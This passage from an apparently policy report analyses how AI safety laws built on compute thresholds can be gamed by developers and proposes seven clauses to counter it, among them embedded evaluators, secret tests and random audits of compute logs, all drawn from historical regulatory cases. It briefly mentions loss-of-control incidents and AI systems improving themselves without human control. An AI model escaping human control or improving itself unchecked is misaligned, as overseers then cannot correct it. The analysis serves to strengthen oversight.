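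Random inspections can be less effective, however, because inspectors often know where to look. In another experiment in Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) doubled inspections at some plants and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose, and the researchers estimated that discretionary inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

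The Gujarat experiment doesn't refute Bevan and Hood, who wanted to stop managers from preparing for a known test. The experiment instead removed the regulator's freedom to visit the worst offenders more often. A regulator can choose to inspect the plants it suspects and still keep the dates secret. It might also make some random visits, to catch offenders nobody suspects and to make it harder for officials to spare their friends.

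Unpredictability can also be unfair. A hospital manager can reasonably object to losing a job over a standard that nobody announced. The objection is much weaker if the manager knew the duty in advance and only the date or the sample of records was secret. Bevan and Hood's proposal is easiest to defend in that form, but the English government never tested it against star ratings in a way that would show how much gaming it prevented.

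### How good the evidence is

The evidence is strongest for the Gujarat audits, because plants were assigned to the new rules at random and the researchers measured pollution rather than relying only on reports. The evidence for the Chinese monitors is the next strongest. They were not randomised, but the jump on the day of the switch is hard to explain by anything other than the switch itself.

The evidence on military inspection is clearly weaker. The archives give exact rejection rates for particular factories, but historians can't compare defence plants with similar ones that had no military representatives, and the defence plants also had better materials. Many separate reports describe the same evasions and exemptions under Gospriemka, so the evidence that it retreated is good, but nobody knows how much it improved quality before then.

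Researchers have shown that people exploit a known assessment schedule, but they have much less evidence on what happens when an authority replaces it with a secret one. The case for separate agencies that report the truth rests on individual investigations, which can't show how many managers stayed honest because they feared being investigated.

The Soviet bonus scheme comes last, even though its theory is the most precise. It required planners to promise not to use what managers told them, and no formula could make that promise believable.

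## Designing AI thresholds that are harder to game

Suppose a law requires any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to test it for dangerous abilities, publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor. The developer calculates and reports its own training compute. The agency reviews the threshold every year, using what it has learned about developers' progress.

A developer can game all three clauses. It can stop training just below 10^26 operations, leave some operations out of the count, or hide an efficiency gain that might lead the agency to lower the threshold. The table gives a rewritten version of the law in seven clauses.

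| Rewritten clause | Gaming it should reduce | Closest historical remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An independent tester examines every model above 10^25 operations, and the results decide the heavier duties | Bunching below 10^26 | The Soviet army's tests of shells before it accepted them |
| 2. Duties rise in steps, and the costliest depend on the size of the company | Bunching | The 1971 Soviet bonus scheme, which paid by the ton |
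| 3. The numbers stay fixed for four years | The ratchet effect | The five-year targets in the same scheme |
| 4. Several measures count, and crossing any one of them is enough | Substitution | The English star ratings, with about 50 targets |
| 5. Test questions stay secret until after the test | Preparing for a known test | The unpredictable assessments that Bevan and Hood proposed |
| 6. The state places evaluators inside large developers | False reports and creative counting | Soviet military representatives |
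| 7. A second team checks random entries in the compute logs | Undercounting | The back-checks in Gujarat |

### A compute filter, then tests

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would make bunching worse if all the duties moved with it. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million and one near the new threshold costs about $10 million. By the notch arithmetic used earlier, if the duties cost $2 million, developers would shrink runs planned at up to about twice the threshold to stay below it. If the only duties are to notify the agency and hand over the model, at a cost of $100,000, they would shrink only runs planned at up to about 16 percent above it.

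The heavier duties then depend on the test results, which is roughly how Heim and Koessler would use compute thresholds. But testing costs money. Suppose 100 models a year cross the threshold, a quick screening test costs $50,000 and a full test costs $1 million. Fully testing every model would cost $100 million. Screening them all and fully testing the 20 strongest would cost $25 million, which is still a lot for a state agency.

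The bigger worry is that the large jump in duties now depends on the test result instead of the compute count, so a developer can gain from under-elicitation, which means testing a model in ways that don't bring out its full capabilities. Using an independent tester with a generous token allowance removes much of that opportunity, but the developer may still know better than the tester how to get the most out of its model.

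Heim and Koessler suggest that precautions can apply to every model above the compute threshold, as long as the regulator can lift them if they turn out to be unnecessary. An inconclusive test then leaves the precautions in place, so a developer that wants them lifted has a reason to help the tester reach a clear answer. If the precautions began only after proof of danger, the developer would benefit from keeping the answer unclear.

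California may soon adopt part of this clause. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) summarises AB 1, a bill to strengthen SB 53 that reached the Legislature on 7 December. Developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, as well as before releasing them. The earlier assessment matters because a model can do harm before any customer sees it. Mowshowitz adds that the bill lowers the model threshold to 10^25 operations. The bill therefore includes the filter, but the test would not be fully independent because developers would do the assessing.

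### Duties that rise in steps or attach to the company

Suppose all duties begin at a single threshold, where a training run costs $100 million and compliance adds $20 million. Developers would shrink runs planned at up to about twice that size. If four thresholds each added $5 million instead, developers would shrink only runs planned at up to about 40 percent above each threshold.

Splitting the threshold into four steps reduces bunching less than it might seem. Each step has a quarter of the original jump in costs, but the gap it leaves is still two fifths as wide. Because there are now four gaps, more developers may trim their training runs, though each by less. The main benefit is that gaming a threshold gains a developer less. A developer that stops just short of the second threshold still has the first set of duties, and reporting a false figure saves it $5 million instead of $20 million.

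Attaching duties to the company goes further, because no single training run then determines whether they apply. AB 1 puts its strongest requirements on companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. SB 53 uses a threshold of $500 million in revenue, which legislators raised from $100 million while considering the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A start-up that spends $800 million of investors' money a year on frontier research but has nothing to sell yet would escape most of SB 53 but still face the strongest duties in AB 1.

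Research spending is easier to disguise than revenue, because a company has to decide what counts as research. A company that spends $120 million on research could book $25 million of it as customer support and fall below the threshold. The leading companies spend billions, so they couldn't get below it this way.

A company test also misses small companies with very efficient methods. One with $40 million to spend could build a dangerous model and avoid the strongest duties. AB 1 partly deals with this by applying some duties to every developer of a frontier model, whatever its size, and those duties matter more as methods become more efficient.

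### Numbers that stay fixed for several years

Fixing the numbers for four years delays the losses that follow from revealing a good result, which helps impatient developers most. In the ratchet model, if a developer reveals a result at the start of the four years, all the losses come three years later than they otherwise would. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the delay reduces their present value by only a quarter. For a developer in a close race, which values a dollar next year at 50 cents, the reduction is seven eighths. A result revealed in the fourth year gets no delay, so developers would probably save some announcements for just after a revision.

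If training methods keep improving at the rate cited earlier, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train at the start of the four years would take about 2.5 × 10^24 by the end, well below even the new filter.

Legislators could write a falling threshold into the law, but they can't be sure it should fall. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it. Regulators may learn that the models just above the line pose little risk, and as computing gets cheaper, the threshold may cover small companies that can barely afford to comply. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats an updating mechanism as a necessary part of any compute threshold. The compromise is to set the procedure for changing the number in advance: the date of the next revision, the evidence the agency will use, and a year's notice of any change.

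Vague exceptions undermined Soviet promises to keep targets fixed. An AI law that promised to keep thresholds fixed for three years would still need some exception, so that the agency could respond to a dangerous model during that time. AB 1 would let California's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident. An agency that can act against one dangerous model in this way has less need to change the threshold for everyone.

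### Why no rule removes both the ratchet and bunching

The third clause gives every developer the same fixed number, which weakens the ratchet effect but does not reduce bunching. Bevan and Hood identified this trade-off between targets based on past performance, which strengthen the ratchet effect, and uniform targets, which encourage bunching.

A law that limits the share of their compute that companies may use for AI research could set the same 40 percent limit for every company, or require each company to cut its share by a fifth from last year's level.

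| Company | Share last year | Common limit | Limit based on its own past |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 percent | 40 percent | 53 percent |
| B | 45 percent | 40 percent | 36 percent |
| C | 30 percent | 40 percent | 24 percent |

Under the common limit, companies A and B cut their shares to 40 percent and stop. Company C may let its share rise towards 40 percent, because nothing rewards it for staying at 30. Bevan and Hood describe the same effect in public services, where a uniform standard pushes the worst performers to improve but lets the best ones get worse.

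Limits based on the past leave no such slack, but they penalize company C for its restraint. If it had padded its research share to 40 percent in the year before the law, its limit would be 32 percent and it could keep using 30. Every company can see this in advance, so each has a reason to inflate its research share in the baseline year.

Averaging the two limits doesn't solve the problem. Company C would get a limit of 32 percent. Each point of padding would raise that limit by 0.4 points instead of 0.8, but the limits for companies with different records would again move closer together.

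If a company's past results affect its limit at all, the company gains by distorting them. But if the regulator ignores those results, the limit will be well above what some companies would have done anyway and well below what others want. Basing each company's limit on its rivals' results avoids the ratchet, provided the rivals don't coordinate, but a company that knows its limit can still stop exactly at it.

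One exception, in theory, is a fee charged on every computing operation at a rate that never changes. Developers would have no threshold to stay under, and their past results wouldn't affect the rate they paid later. But the fee wouldn't show whether a model is dangerous, and the agency would have to ignore everything it learned to keep the rate constant. If it adjusted the rate based on what it learned, developers would again have a reason to hide that information.

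For compute thresholds, bunching just below the limit is probably preferable to hidden capacity because it is easier to detect. An auditor who finds a training run at 0.98 × 10^26 operations knows where to start investigating. Capacity that a company never reveals leaves much less evidence, as the small number of hidden-reserve cases in the Soviet files suggests.

### Several measures at once

Kaplan's extra measures would make it harder for developers to shift effort to whatever a compute count misses, but legislators would have to decide how to combine the measures.

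A rule with several thresholds is harder to game if crossing any one of them is enough to trigger it, because a developer then has to stay below all of them. California's SB 1047 instead required a model to cross two. According to *The role of compute thresholds*, the version that the Legislature passed covered a new model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. A developer could therefore have avoided the rule by staying under either number. Falling chip prices would also have brought more and more models under the cost threshold without any gaming.

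The drawback is false alarms. Suppose four measures each catch 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless ones, with independent errors.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One measure | 90 percent | 5 percent |
| Any one of four | Almost 100 percent | 19 percent |
| All four together | 66 percent | Almost none |

In practice, the errors would overlap, so the differences would be smaller. But a developer that games one measure escapes the last rule completely, while under the second rule it still has to get past the other three measures.

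A one-in-five chance of heavy duties would be hard for a small firm with a harmless model to bear. The extra measures should therefore apply only to large developers, and when a developer crosses one, the regulator should ask questions before imposing duties. Most performance indicators are, in a phrase Bevan and Hood borrow, "tin openers rather than dials". They give an inspector a reason to look inside but don't give a reliable reading by themselves.

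The measures also have to mean the same thing at every company. oaoage notes that each developer measures pretraining loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses fall but not the losses themselves. A legal limit of 0.70 would be stricter at one company than at another until both used the same test data. Kaplan has offered to share data with OpenAI, which would be a first step toward a common test.

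### Tests that stay secret until afterwards

Common test data creates a new problem, because a developer that knows the data can easily and deliberately lower its model's score. The English health service also adapted to a known measure when the government set a target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. Bevan and Hood recount that a voter questioned Tony Blair about this in the 2005 election campaign, because patients in many places could not book an appointment more than 48 hours ahead.

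An AI regulator could publish which dangerous skills it tests for, the score that triggers regulatory duties and the token allowance, but keep the questions secret and change them for each round of testing. It could release used questions so that outsiders could judge whether they were fair. This would be expensive because experts would have to write new questions for every round, and the regulator would never be able to release some of the questions about weapons.

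Companies could make the same fairness objection as hospital managers. The objection is strong if a fine depends on a secret test, but weaker if a high score only triggers duties that the law describes in full, and if the company can demand a second test by a different team before those duties begin.

Secrecy also protects the agency from criticism. If its answer key contained errors, nobody outside could find out until the agency had acted on the results. A small outside panel with access to the questions would help, though every extra reader makes a leak more likely.

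### Evaluators inside the company, and who pays them

An evaluator who works inside an AI company can see the finished model, as an outside tester does, but also which tests the company abandoned and why a compute figure changed. Amodei proposed embedding evaluators in September 2026, a month before Anthropic gave METR's staff such access. A White House accord calls for similar steps across the industry.

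AB 1 would go further by having the state assign evaluators to large developers, which is probably the most important part of the proposal. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow down. A company that chooses its evaluators and can stop inviting them is still partly policing itself, even if everyone involved is honest.

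| Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What an evaluator risks by reporting bad news | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | The company | Losing the client | The old Gujarat audits |
| The state | The state, with extra payments from the company | Losing the extra payments | Soviet military representatives before the ban of 1934 |
| The state | A common fund | Much less | The reformed Gujarat audits |

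Bauer-Kahan's summary of AB 1 covers how evaluators are assigned but not how they are paid, and the Gujarat experiment changed both. Paying them from a common fund that all large developers contribute to would be the safest choice. Ten evaluators per company at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, roughly what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every hour in the third quarter of 2026.

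Evaluators can be lenient for reasons other than money. One who has worked beside the same engineers for two years may not want to embarrass them, or may hope for a job with them. Soviet directors couldn't dismiss military representatives, yet some representatives still signed false delivery reports. Moving evaluators between companies every year would help, but each would need months to learn how a new company works. Evaluators would also carry one company's secrets into another, which developers would resist.

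Formal independence may not be enough either. Bevan and Hood note that England set up several semi-independent bodies to make its target system more credible, but that most had too little independence to add much.

There may also be too few evaluators. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. These governments would all compete with each other and with the AI companies for the same small group of specialists. If California can find only half the people it needs, it would do better to place them at the largest developers than to send underqualified people everywhere.

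### Random checks of compute logs

Ten people can't watch every job on 100,000 chips, so under the last clause data centres send their compute logs straight to the agency, much as China's automatic air monitors send their readings, and a second team checks a random sample.

The team is much more likely to catch a mislabeled training run if it favors jobs that use more compute when it draws its sample. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 jobs and spends a fifth of its compute on one of them, a training run that it labels as serving customers. If the team picks 20 jobs at random, it has a 0.2 percent chance of including that run. If it makes each job's chance of selection proportional to its compute, 20 draws have a 99 percent chance of including it.

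The checks also need to be backed by large fines. If a false figure saves $20 million and the checks expose it half the time, the fine has to be more than $40 million to deter it. The three state laws allow only $1 million for a first violation.

Companies will complain that the logs reveal what they are researching. A cloud provider can confirm a company's total compute without revealing this, but most of the gaming is likely to be in how the company labels its jobs, and checking the labels requires looking at the jobs. Inspectors could do this at the company and report only their conclusions.

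A back-check of training compute is also less conclusive than one of chimney smoke. The second team in Gujarat could measure the smoke again, but nobody will repeat a $100 million training run to confirm how much compute it used, so a team checking compute can only compare records with one another. It also can't say whether generating synthetic data counts as training unless the law has already adopted an accounting rule for it.

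### What the proposals of 2026 include

| Clause | Position by 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Filter, then tests | AB 1 has the lower line, but developers assess their own models; Amodei wants outside testing |
| 2. Company-based duties | In AB 1, by research spending; already in SB 53, by revenue |
| 3. Fixed numbers | Missing from Amodei's five principles and the AB 1 summary; California will review its definitions every year |
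| 4. Several measures | Kaplan and Pachocki both favour them for limits on capability |
| 5. Secret tests | Missing from the five principles and the AB 1 summary |
| 6. Embedded evaluators | In the five principles and AB 1 |
| 7. Random log checks | Missing from the five principles and the AB 1 summary; Dean and Larsen propose something similar for compute quotas |

Amodei's first three principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The other two are speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and pacing of the whole frontier. These would add new numbers to the law, and the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei favours would be another notch. A developer could avoid the wait by calling a new model an update to an old one, unless the law defined how different a model has to be to count as new.

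*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California, is less specific about numbers. It treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape the state's approach for years. It also recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

AB 1 responds to the last of these recommendations. It widens the definition of a reportable incident to include the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026, and requires a report within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk. The wider definition closes a gap, but the deadlines are easier to game because a company can meet the 24-hour limit with a nearly empty report. Also requiring a fuller report within, say, two weeks would make this tactic less useful.

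Mowshowitz strongly endorses AB 1, assumes that legislators will fix its technical problems, and expects it to pass in a similar form. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled but could advance once Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Even then, the White House might not welcome a bill.
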